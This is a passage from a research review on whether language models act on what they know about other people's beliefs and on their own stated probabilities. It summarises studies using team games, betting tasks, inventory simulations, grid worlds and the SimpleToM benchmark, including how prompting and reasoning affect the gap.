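The second control keeps the story but replaces the action with a direct question. Ackerman tested six of the seven models this way, leaving out Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it didn't consistently give one-word answers. The models were right 99.7% of the time (one mistake in about 300 answers) when asked what B believes the container holds in cases where B is wrong, and 95.0% of the time when asked whether B knows for certain what the container holds.

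These models can work out what B believes when asked, and they can choose the right action when told what B believes. But they mostly fail to work out B's beliefs unprompted when choosing an action. That fits the textbook's explanation that models have the ability but don't use it unless asked. It also resembles what Zhou and colleagues found in 2023, when a hint about what kind of information mattered was enough to improve the models' choices.

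Ackerman scored the question about B's belief only on stories in which B was wrong, but the typical mistake in the game was to tell B something when B was right, so the two controls don't fully fit together. Nobody has shown, even with the 99.7% figure, that the models would say, if asked, that B's belief was still correct in those stories. They probably would, since it only requires comparing two things they can name.

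The list also doesn't completely rule out a missing connection between belief and action. It states B's belief in the prompt, where a model can easily use it. Without the list, a model might represent the belief internally while reading the story but fail to use it, and a test of answers alone can't distinguish this from never having worked the belief out.

### Not knowing that one doesn't know

The paper's most striking result is about the models' own ignorance, but the game is a poor measure of it. Suppose the model saw an apple go into the box and then left while others stayed. If it asks B, its team loses half a point and gains one, a net 0.5. If it passes and answers "apple", it gains one point if the apple is still there. Passing is therefore the better choice if the model thinks the chance that nobody touched the box is above 50%, but Ackerman counts it as an error.

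In one of the failed trials he prints, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned this way. It noted that someone might have moved the brick it had seen, compared the points for asking and passing, decided that the brick was probably still in the bag, and passed.

The direct questions are better evidence here because they don't involve points. When Ackerman asked whether the model itself knew for certain what the container held, the six models were right only 61.5% of the time on average, compared with 95.0% for the same question about B. Three of them scored between 50% and 52.5%. They accounted for the chance that B had missed something while out of the room but didn't apply the same reasoning to themselves. Children also seem to learn this late. Ackerman cites research that found a similar ability only in those over five.

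With the list, six of the seven models scored 100% on this task. But the list included a reminder that things can happen while the player is out of the room, which the models had failed to account for.

### What seven models can tell us

The averages come from only seven models. On True vs False Belief, GPT-5.2 had already scored 98.3% with the story, so nearly all of the improvement came from the other six, whose average rose from about 59% to 97%. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large rise. But each model's score rests on 60 trials that repeat six basic combinations of beliefs, and all seven models had partly succeeded to begin with.

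Weaker models behaved differently. Ackerman gave the list to the seven weakest models still available, and their average score on True vs False Belief rose only from 42.9% to 50.2%. Kimi K2 and GPT-4.1 Mini each improved by over 40 points, but the other five gained little or got worse. They had no trouble reading the list, and most could answer direct questions about B's belief, but they failed to turn a stated belief into the right action. Llama 3 failed in much the same way when Riemer and colleagues told it what its partner was about to do.

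The two studies therefore agree more than they first appear to. Weak models can't reliably choose the right action even when given the relevant facts about the other player. More capable models can, but they don't work out those facts unless something prompts them to. It is unknown whether this is still true of the strongest models of late 2026, though GPT-5.2's result suggests it may not be, at least in a game this short.

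### Longer tasks

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks that take more than one move. The models control agents in a simulated house, usually three at a time. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, knows things the others don't, and can send only a few messages. For example, one might know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another can reach it. To make sure the tasks were otherwise feasible, the researchers kept only those that agents could complete when everyone had all the information.

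The agents also answered questions at the end of each run about what the others knew. On the harder half of the benchmark, seven models answered 45.0% of these questions correctly on average, but none of them completed any task in all three attempts. The paper's headline comparison of 45.0% with 0.0% exaggerates the gap because the standard for the tasks is stricter. On single attempts, the models completed about 5% of tasks, which is still far below their score on the questions. The gap is also wide for o3, a reasoning model, which answered 52.5% of the questions correctly and completed 5.0% of the tasks.

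On the easier half, however, there was hardly any gap. The models averaged about 19% on both tasks and questions, and Gemini Flash completed 42.5% of the tasks while answering only 27.5% of the questions correctly. A program generated the harder tasks using earlier tasks as examples, and current models had failed nine out of ten of those examples. This process favored tasks on which models act badly, so it's not surprising that acting fell further behind answering on the harder half.

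The failures are more informative than the size of the gap. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 of them and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark built from failures in teams of AI agents, warns that some such failures are faults of protocol or tool use and don't involve beliefs. But several of Juneja and colleagues' cases are hard to explain that way. In one, an agent knew the right cabinet but told its partners only after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one.

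## Do models act on their own stated beliefs?

Capable models usually make one-off choices that fit the probabilities they state, at least when they can reason first. Weaker models are less consistent. Over longer tasks, even capable models can identify a problem correctly and then respond to it badly.

This section is about a model's own stated beliefs about the world, not the beliefs it attributes to other people. If Matt's assistant said that the burgers were probably contaminated and then ordered him one, it would be failing to act on its own stated belief. If it said that Matt hadn't heard about the contamination but didn't warn him, it would be failing to act on what it said about Matt's beliefs. Testing for the first failure separately shows whether models have trouble acting on beliefs even when they don't have to track what someone else believes.

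### A bet with known payoffs

In the usual test, a researcher asks the model for a probability, offers it a choice with known payoffs, and checks whether the choice fits the probability.

Suppose a model reads a patient's medical profile and puts the chance of chronic kidney disease at 15%. In a separate conversation, the researcher offers it a bet that gains 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise:

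expected gain = 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.50 points

A consistent model should accept. If the bet gained only 4 points, the expected gain would be 0.15 × 4 − 0.85 × 1 = −0.25 points, and the model should decline. In general, a bet that gains r points or loses 1 is worth taking when the probability of winning is above 1/(r + 1), which is 10% for the first bet and 20% for the second.

A mismatch can have several causes. The model may be bad at working out bets, avoid risk, or reach a different estimate in the second conversation. The researcher may also have measured the belief badly. Some researchers ask for a number, while others ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask "true or false?" and read off the probability the model gives to the word "true". These methods can give quite different results for the same model.

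### Betting against a market

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 open questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. They measured each model's belief both as a stated probability and from a true-or-false answer. They then gave the model the market's probability and $100 to bet with. A consistent model bets on "yes" if its own probability is higher than the market's and on "no" if it is lower.

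No model bet in line with its stated belief more than 79% of the time under any condition, and under many conditions the GPT models bet against their beliefs more often than not. General trouble with betting doesn't explain this, because six of the seven models always chose the right side when betting on whether a fair coin would land heads at a wrong market price. GPT-4o and both Gemini models also bet exactly the right amount.

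Random bets would match a model's beliefs about half the time, so a model that scores well below that is probably following some other rule, which it may have picked up from the prompt. The sample prompt that Pal and colleagues print contains a worked example of a correct bet on "yes" but none of a bet on "no". A model that followed the example by always betting "yes" would bet against its belief whenever it thought the event less likely than the market did. The coin-toss results don't rule this out, because that prompt had an example for each side.

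Models had also already seen the market price when the prompt told them to form an estimate before betting. Suppose a model first says 50%, sees a price of 45%, and revises its estimate to 43%. A bet on "no" fits the new estimate, which is below the price, but the test compares the bet with the old estimate, which is above it, and counts a contradiction. The results therefore probably exaggerate how often models bet against their estimate at the time.

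### Does the stated probability explain the decision?

Researchers can also test consistency without assuming that a model acts to gain points or money. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* by asking for a probability and a diagnosis in separate conversations.

First, once we know the model's stated probability, its decision should not help us predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of heart disease for two groups of patients, but diagnoses it only in the first group. If the first group turns out to have heart disease more often than the second, the model's decisions reflected information that its stated probability left out. Second, the model should be more likely to choose actions that suit a sick patient when it states a higher probability of disease.

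Yamin and colleagues ran these tests on GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, with 200 cases for each of four tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, but the stronger models failed by small margins. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 at high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. On the second test, nine combinations clearly moved in the right direction, and only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly moved in the wrong one.

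A model can fail the first test without hiding anything. For example, it might report both 27% and 33% as 30%, while its decisions still reflect the difference. Passing both tests wouldn't prove much about honesty either, because a sophisticated model could deceive and still pass them, as Yamin and colleagues point out.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked more broadly whether a single number can predict how a model will answer many different questions about the same case. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas: assessing patients for kidney disease, identifying werewolves in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social-science experiments.

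For each case, the models answered 16 questions, three about how likely something was and thirteen that required a decision. Most of the decisions came in matched sets. One set, for example, expressed the same 10% threshold in three ways: the bet that gains 9 points or loses 1, an instruction to screen the patient if the probability is at least 10%, and a statement that missing a case is nine times as bad as screening a healthy person.

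Smolin and Wilder then estimated one underlying degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single stated probability predicted nearly as well as all the other answers together, and in the best models it provided over 90% of the predictive performance above chance.

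Weaker models were less predictable and more sensitive to wording. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. This difference was largely absent in the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder plotted.

These results are much more favourable than those of Pal and colleagues, but the standard is more lenient. Smolin and Wilder's main analysis allows each question to have its own threshold, so a model that takes a bet only at a 60% chance or higher, when 33% would justify it, is still predictable even though it often turns down good bets. Their separate check of the thresholds suggests that the strongest model mostly avoided this problem. Every prompt also asked for reasoning before the answer, and most of the decision prompts stated a threshold, costs or payoffs. That encourages a model to write down a probability and then apply it, so the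 results may not hold when the prompt doesn't mention probability.

### The knowing-doing gap

Some models work out what to do and then do something else, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured it with a game in which a model chooses among several buttons, each of which gives random rewards around an average the model doesn't know. To do well, it has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

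A standard solution gives each button a score equal to its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has tried less often. The player then presses the button with the highest score. Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, a medium-sized open model from Google, to calculate these scores and act on them in 64 games of 50 steps.

The model correctly calculated which button to press in 87% of steps. Even in those steps, it pressed the best button among those it had already tried (58%) more often than the one with the highest score (21%).

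This looks more like a reluctance to try new buttons than a general failure to act on conclusions. When Schmied and colleagues made sure the model had tried every button at the start, it performed almost as well as the standard solution. The size of the gap also depends on the model. In a similar three-button test in *PaperGuide* (2026), the smaller Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of steps. It chose the right button in 41.6% of those steps, not much more than the third expected from guessing. The paper therefore points to a lack of knowledge as that model's main problem.

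Newer models show a gap between stated beliefs and actions in longer tasks. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Each week, the model read noisy figures, such as port delays and demand, wrote down what it thought was happening, and placed an order. The skill score in the table is 0 for a simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs and 1 for a program that makes careful statistical use of the same figures.

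| Model | Hidden problems identified (%) | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88 | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87 | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84 | −0.23 |

All four models detected nearly the same share of problems, but two of them did worse than a rule that detected none. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified congestion at the port but ordered nothing for a warehouse that had been empty for two weeks, because it counted goods stuck behind the congestion as stock on the way. When a canal closed for two weeks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead bought so much extra freight and stock that it was still paying for them after the canal reopened.

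Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models' trouble is in control, not in perceiving the state of the world. But a model can identify a disruption and still be wrong about how long it will last. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have expected the canal to stay closed for much longer, in which case its orders fitted a mistaken belief. The comparison program had an advantage because it knew the exact probability of each disruption continuing, while the models had only a description in words.

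### Bad moves in a grid world

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 200 runs (3,194 moves) in which the small open model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. The model saw the whole map at every step. They tried to separate three possible causes of a bad move: a wrong belief about the situation, a preference for the wrong square, and a failure to turn belief and preference into the right move.

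To estimate beliefs, the researchers trained small programs called probes to read the model's position, and whether it had the key and the door was open, from its internal activity. To estimate preferences, they looked for the values of different squares that best explained the model's own moves. They then divided the expected loss from each move into two parts:

expected loss = belief–action gap + cost of uncertainty

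The belief–action gap is the value a model loses by not choosing the best move for its estimated belief. The cost of uncertainty is how much better the model could do if it knew its situation exactly. The researchers measured both quantities for a move the model had to make immediately and for the move it made after reasoning.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
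| Cost of uncertainty | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Reasoning reduced the belief–action gap by over 40%, even though the probes became less accurate at locating the model. In situations they hadn't been trained on, their top prediction was within one square of the model's true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the model's moves improved for some reason other than a more accurate representation of its position.

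That is plausible, but the measurements are indirect. The model had typically settled on a move halfway through its reasoning, so it may no longer have needed its position by the end, when the probes were applied. The estimated preferences are even weaker evidence. They predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent gap before reasoning could therefore come from poor estimates of the model's preferences.

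In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens. A larger analysis tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned, along with its answers to six questions about the situation. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. Most changes in the preferred move therefore didn't come from the model correcting or losing one of these facts.

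The model's written reasoning had a much stronger effect. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence into it saying that the model's second-favourite move was correct. The model always switched to that move when it had given a probability below 70% to the move it would otherwise have made, and it still switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. The researchers acknowledge that these results don't identify the cause of each bad move, but they suggest that a correct belief about the map was often not enough to determine what the model did.

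### Model, task or measurement?

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. Stronger models were more consistent in both Yamin and colleagues' study and Smolin and Wilder's. Pal and colleagues mostly tested models that were older or smaller than the best of these. But Smolin and Wilder tested none of Pal and colleagues' models, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in results comes from the models and how much from the tests.

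Tool use gives a cleaner comparison. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models which tools, such as a search engine, a task required, and then checked which ones they used. On tasks that required tools, the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B scored 98.7 out of 100 for naming them but only 57.3 for using them. The reasoning version scored 97.7 and 97.2. The tasks and method were the same, so the difference must come from the model. But reasoning training doesn't guarantee that a model will use the tools it names. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, scored 98.6 and 55.9.

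The size of the gap also depends on the task. GPT-5 scored 94.2 for recognising that a task required no tools, but 58.5 for not using them. (Using a search engine to check an answer isn't necessarily inconsistent with saying that one could manage without it.) *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found a far smaller gap in cancer treatment decisions, where frontier models mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but didn't choose it in only 3.1% to 9.1% of cases. Even these figures may be too high, because a model can mention an option without believing it is best. An agent managing stock for half a year, by contrast, has to connect its diagnosis to quantities, delays and costs, so it has many more chances to make a mistake.

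Another experiment by Pal and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that a model's apparent consistency depends on how researchers measure its confidence. They told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether the models stuck to the ones they were more confident in. The score runs from −1, for a model that always gives up its most confident answers first, to +1. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored +0.64 when the researchers measured its confidence by asking each question 100 times, but −0.89 when they used the probability of a single true-or-false answer.

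Beliefs can also change between conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written. A test that takes the belief from one conversation and the decision from another will count some of this variation as inconsistency. The variation still matters in practice, because a user who asks for a probability today and a decision tomorrow will have the same problem.

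### From the model's own beliefs to other people's

Models can fail to act on a belief even when a task doesn't involve anyone else's mind, so a gap between explicit and applied theory of mind needn't come from a problem specific to theory of mind. Gemma 2 calculated which button to press but pressed another. Similarly, GPT-4 predicted its partner's next move in the Battle of the Sexes but didn't act on the prediction. These two failures may still have different causes.

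A model acting on its own belief can go by the facts as it understands them, but to predict what Mary will do with the mouldy Pringles, it has to set those facts aside. A model that always acted on its own beliefs would do well in a betting test, but it might still predict that Mary will report the mould. GPT-5's results fit this. It did badly on SimpleToM's applied questions, even though its decisions matched its stated probabilities fairly well in Yamin and colleagues' medical tasks.

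A model can track other people's beliefs and still fail to track its own. In Ackerman's team game, models were much better at saying whether a teammate knew what was in a container than at saying whether they themselves knew.

Games with hidden information come closer to combining the two problems, because a player's own beliefs are about an opponent's cards or strategy. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* that models' internal estimates were usually more accurate than their stated ones, but adding the internal estimates to the prompt didn't consistently improve their play.

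A direct test would keep the model, the story and the payoffs the same and change only whose belief matters. For example, a model could bet on whether the can contains mouldy chips, and then on whether Mary will pay for it. None of these studies made that comparison, so they can't show whether a model that fails the second bet would also have failed the first.

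## Does the gap close with reminders or reasoning?

On SimpleToM, the gap nearly closes when the prompt reminds a capable model to think about what each character knows and also lets it reason in writing. Either one alone usually leaves a large gap, especially on judgment. Without such prompting, most reasoning models still make many of the same mistakes, and GPT-5 does only about as well as GPT-4o prompted to think step by step.

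### Missing ability or unused knowledge

Saxena and colleagues set out two hypotheses about the gap. Under the missing-ability hypothesis, a model can recognise that Mary doesn't know about the mould but lacks some of the reasoning needed to work out what she will do. Under the unused-knowledge hypothesis, it has enough knowledge about people to predict her behaviour but doesn't reliably apply it. Developers would have to train a missing ability into the model, but a better prompt might be enough to get it to use knowledge it already has.

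The obvious way to test these hypotheses is to help the model and see whether it recovers. If a prompt only repeats something the model has already said, and the model then correctly predicts that Mary will pay, it must already have been able to infer her behaviour from her ignorance. Recovery is harder to interpret if the help includes a solved example, because the model may have learned from it. Saxena and colleagues accept this limit, saying that recovery shows that ordinary testing understates what a model can achieve, but not that the model already had all the necessary knowledge. A failure to recover doesn't prove that an ability is missing either, since a different kind of help might have worked.

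The hypotheses also overlap. Noticing that Mary's ignorance matters could itself count as an ability, and a model that never notices it unprompted would then lack that ability even if it can do everything else. The same model could also have knowledge about behaviour that it doesn't use and be unable to judge behaviour. Asking which step the help repairs is therefore more useful than choosing one hypothesis for every model and question.

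### Help on SimpleToM

Gu and colleagues tried a mental-state reminder, which puts the awareness question and the model's own answer, right or wrong, before the behaviour or judgment question. They also tried a general chain-of-thought prompt and a directed one, which adds the sentence "Think carefully about what each person is aware or not aware of." In another test, they put a similar hint in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a question, but required an immediate answer.

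The table shows percentage accuracy on behaviour, then on judgment.

| Help | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| Hint about awareness, immediate answer | 68.6 / 20.5 | 83.3 / 15.4 | 88.9 / 52.2 |
| Mental-state reminder, immediate answer | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
| General chain of thought | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
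| Directed chain of thought | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
| Directed chain of thought and reminder | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

The reminder greatly improved all three models' predictions of behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's predictions were right 96.9% of the time. Its answers about awareness were right 97.9% of the time, so this is about as well as it could do by always following them. Its errors without the reminder therefore seem to come almost entirely from failing to take Mary's ignorance into account, since it can predict what an ignorant shopper would do.

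On judgment, however, only one of the eight models that received reminders, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did well. GPT-4 came next with 54.0%, barely above chance. Even when the prompt included its own statement that the character didn't know about the problem (the mould, in Mary's story), GPT-4o still called the character's behaviour unreasonable in 58% of stories. GPT-3.5 wrongly stated in most of its reminders that the character knew, so its behaviour score rose only from 7.6% to 12.2%.

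A model given a general chain-of-thought prompt may still not consider what each person knows. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying it to a community garden. With the general prompt, GPT-4o noted the snake, reasoned that the neighbour would worry about safety, and predicted that he would keep his distance and call animal control. With the directed prompt, it wrote that the neighbour didn't know about the snake and predicted that he would offer to help.

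The hint and reasoning help much more together than separately, especially on judgment. For GPT-4o, the hint alone added 5 points to the judgment score and general reasoning alone added 24, but the directed chain of thought, which combines a hint with reasoning, added 71. The two hints were worded slightly differently and appeared in different parts of the prompt, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Still, Llama-3.1-405B showed almost the same pattern. On behaviour, the hint alone helped Llama nearly as much as the hint with reasoning, and general reasoning alone had no effect. Predicting what Mary will do seems to require little more than remembering that she doesn't know, but judging her also requires the model to work out why her ignorance excuses her.

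Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes failed at that last step even with the directed prompt. In one story, William has an infected spider bite on his stomach, and a colleague invites him to play beach volleyball and expects him to accept enthusiastically. Claude noted that the story left open whether the colleague knew about the bite, but concluded that the colleague's expectation was unreasonable "regardless of awareness of the specific issue". When reminded of its earlier answer that the colleague probably didn't know, Claude called him reasonable.

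With the directed prompt and the reminder together, GPT-4o's explicit-to-applied gap shrank from 63 points to under 2. Gu and colleagues see the need for such specific help as a sign that these abilities are fragile. A vaguer system prompt, which told models to consider everyone's mental state but didn't mention awareness, changed their behaviour scores by only −2 to +6 points. Asking GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to take on a persona, such as a lawyer or a psychologist, also left the gap wide, although the lawyer persona slightly improved their judgments.

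### Does a reminder give the answer away?

A reminder prompts the model to consider what Mary knows, so one could object that it removes the difficulty that applied questions are meant to measure. In effect, the behaviour question becomes "Mary doesn't know about the mould, so what will she do?"

The objection is right about what the scores measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 96.9% doesn't measure applied theory of mind or show that the model would cope on its own. A reminder would also be of little practical use to Matt's assistant, because anyone who knew to ask it whether Matt had heard about the hormone could warn him directly.

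But the reminder still helps diagnose why a model fails. It adds no information that the model hadn't produced itself, so a large improvement shows that the model could do the later steps once reminded of the right fact. GPT-4o's judgments improved only a little, which shows that it failed even after being reminded of the relevant fact. In Ackerman's team game, giving models a list of what each player believed separated these two kinds of failure in a similar way.

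The objection applies less to the directed chain-of-thought prompt, which doesn't mention Mary or the mould and which a developer could include in every conversation. But the prompt still singles out awareness from the other things that might matter. An assistant planning a dinner might also have to consider allergies, cost and which guests don't get along, and it can't have a separate instruction for everything. The instruction could also make a model assume too readily that people don't know something. SimpleToM can't detect that problem because none of its characters know the key fact.

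The general chain-of-thought prompt is the fairest of these tests because it contains no hints about what to consider. It reduced GPT-4o's gap from 63 points to 45, Llama-3.1-405B's from 64 to 52, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 52 to 40. By that measure, reasoning helps these models apply their knowledge, but most of the gap remains.

### Help for smaller models

Saxena and colleagues tested reminders, worked examples and brief retraining on three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. For a worked example, the prompt included an answered behaviour question about a related story. For brief retraining, they attached a small set of extra weights to the top quarter of the model's layers and trained them for three steps to favour the right answer to the same kind of question. They then asked the new question and reset the extra weights before the next one. The model's original weights never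 changed, and the whole process took about 0.4 seconds per question for the two smaller models.

The table again shows percentage accuracy on behaviour, then on judgment.

| Help | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 / 74.0 | 28.9 / 26.2 | 69.6 / 3.1 |
| Mental-state reminder | 62.0 / 85.4 | 63.2 / 34.0 | 74.8 / 17.6 |
| Worked example | 60.5 / 45.4 | 66.0 / 14.0 | 73.4 / 26.8 |
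| Brief retraining | 55.0 / 74.5 | 37.1 / 26.4 | 71.4 / 5.3 |
| Reminder and retraining | 66.4 / 86.4 | 69.7 / 33.7 | 77.3 / 18.7 |

The reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour score by 34 points, and retraining added only another 6.5. Qwen-2.5-7B seems to have gained more from retraining, which raised its score over the whole test by 5.5 points. But two-thirds of that gain came from the awareness question, where its score rose from 83.6% to 94.7%, so it is little evidence of better applied theory of mind.

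As a control, Saxena and colleagues also trained the extra weights on the text of related stories without answers. This changed each model's overall score by less than a point, so the benefit of retraining came from seeing a right answer. Retraining is therefore weaker evidence of unused knowledge than the reminder, which gives no answers.

Worked examples helped with behaviour but had mixed effects on judgment. Llama-3.1-8B's judgment score fell from 26.2% to 14.0% and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 74.0% to 45.4%, while GPT-oss-20B's rose from 3.1% to 26.8%. Every example was an answered behaviour question, so Llama and Qwen may have learned something about answering those questions that didn't carry over to judgment, perhaps just which kind of option tends to be right. An example from a different kind of story raised GPT-oss-20B's judgment score more, to 42.2%, but that is still below chance.

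Gu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, and the reminder seemed to harm its judgment score, which fell from 54.6% to 27.2%. In Saxena and colleagues' study, that score rose from 26.2% to 34.0%. The model's scores without help differed greatly between the two studies, but its scores with the reminder were fairly close, at 60% and 63% on behaviour and 27% and 34% on judgment. Stating the character's ignorance seems to make the model less sensitive to how researchers ask the question, but it also seems to replace near-random judgments with consistently harsh ones, much like those of larger models.

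Saxena and colleagues conclude that part of the gap is recoverable, as the unused-knowledge hypothesis predicts, and leave open whether the rest reflects a missing ability. Their method can't settle this because it ranked the answer options by probability, without letting the models write out any reasoning first. The chain-of-thought condition only added an instruction to think step by step, so even GPT-oss-20B, a reasoning model, had no chance to reason. GPT-4o judged badly when it was given a reminder but had to answer immediately, and well when it could reason first. The smaller models might have improved with reasoning too.

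### Beliefs that change

The DynToM benchmark provides better evidence for a missing ability. Its stories have five scenes, and the characters' mental states change between them. In one story, Henry, a business analyst, becomes suspicious of some hotel guests and then learns that they were on a scavenger hunt. Later, he investigates thefts by the staff. Saxena and colleagues classify a question about Henry's belief in a single scene as explicit and a question about how his belief changes over the five scenes as applied. Unlike an applied question in SimpleToM, the second kind doesn't ask for a prediction or judgment of behaviour.

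The questions have seven or eight options, so guessing would score about 14%. To test whether the models were failing because they had misidentified the mental states, Saxena and colleagues gave them a table that correctly listed each character's belief, emotion, intention and action in every scene. A model only had to read down the column to see how Henry's belief had changed.

| Help | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-oss-20B |
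|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 19.7 | 13.0 |
| The model's own table | 38.4 | 20.8 | 14.3 |
| Table of correct mental states | 42.2 | 22.0 | 14.5 |
| Worked examples | 39.9 | 32.6 | 13.3 |

The correct table hardly helped Llama-3.1-8B, which did much better with worked examples, so these failures can't come mainly from getting the mental states wrong. They also seem different from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures on SimpleToM, where repeating one correct belief fixed nearly every prediction.

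Still, the missing ability may have nothing to do with theory of mind. GPT-oss-20B scored about the same as guessing no matter what help it got, so it may have been unable to handle the long stories and many options without reasoning. A comparison with stories about something other than a mental state, such as a hotel's changing room prices, would help show whether beliefs are especially difficult.

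### Reasoning models on SimpleToM

Reasoning models don't close the gap without help in Gu and colleagues' results, even though directed reasoning works so well. The table shows percentage accuracy, with GPT-4o's scores for comparison.

| Model | Date of version | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| o1, high reasoning effort | December 2024 | 60.2 | 33.3 |
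| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 66.8 | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o, general chain of thought | May 2024 | 62.8 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o, directed chain of thought | May 2024 | 87.4 | 86.7 |

The scores don't improve with newer models. The finished version of o1 scored more than 25 points lower than its preview on both questions, and GPT-5 didn't return to the preview's level. GPT-5 scores within two points of GPT-4o, a model released over a year earlier, when GPT-4o is told to think step by step. When the prompt also includes a sentence about awareness, GPT-4o beats every reasoning model in the table.

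Gu and colleagues suggest that o1-preview did well because its long reasoning let it re-examine its reasoning and backtrack. It wrote an average of 536 tokens (words or parts of words) for each behaviour question, while GPT-4o wrote about 230 with the directed prompt. But length can't be the whole explanation, and the content of the reasoning seems to matter more. GPT-4o did better than o1-preview with less than half the text, and setting o1 to high reasoning effort added only about one point to each score.

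That doesn't explain why o1-preview's reasoning covered the right things more often than its successors' reasoning did. OpenAI may have changed what it trained the models on, or later models may handle a two-sentence story as an easy problem that needs little reasoning. Higher reasoning effort didn't improve the results, which is some evidence against the second explanation. OpenAI doesn't show the models' full reasoning, so outsiders can't easily check whether GPT-5's reasoning left out Mary's ignorance or included it and still led to an answer that blamed her. The 2026 results for GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash don't help settle this, because both models ran with little or no reasoning.

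### Can a model think too much?

Results from other story benchmarks are just as uneven. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four ordinary ones on three benchmarks. HiToM asks where characters think an object is, with beliefs about other characters' beliefs nested up to four deep. ToMATO asks about the thoughts and feelings of people in role-played conversations, and ToMBench covers a broad mix of mental states. None of the three benchmarks separates explicit from applied theory of mind, so the results show whether reasoning helps with these stories in general, not whether it closes the gap.

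The table shows percentage accuracy for eight of the nine models. The Qwen3 comparisons best isolate the effect of reasoning, because each tests the same model with reasoning off and on.

| Model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 74.7 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4 | 78.2 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.9 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
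| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 55.8 | 70.5 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 48.1 | 64.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 58.6 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 68.0 | 71.4 | 77.5 |

Reasoning models did better in every pair on ToMBench and worse in every pair on ToMATO, though sometimes by very little. Results on HiToM were mixed. DeepSeek-R1 did especially badly with four minds in the chain, scoring 19.6% against DeepSeek-V3's 60.8%.

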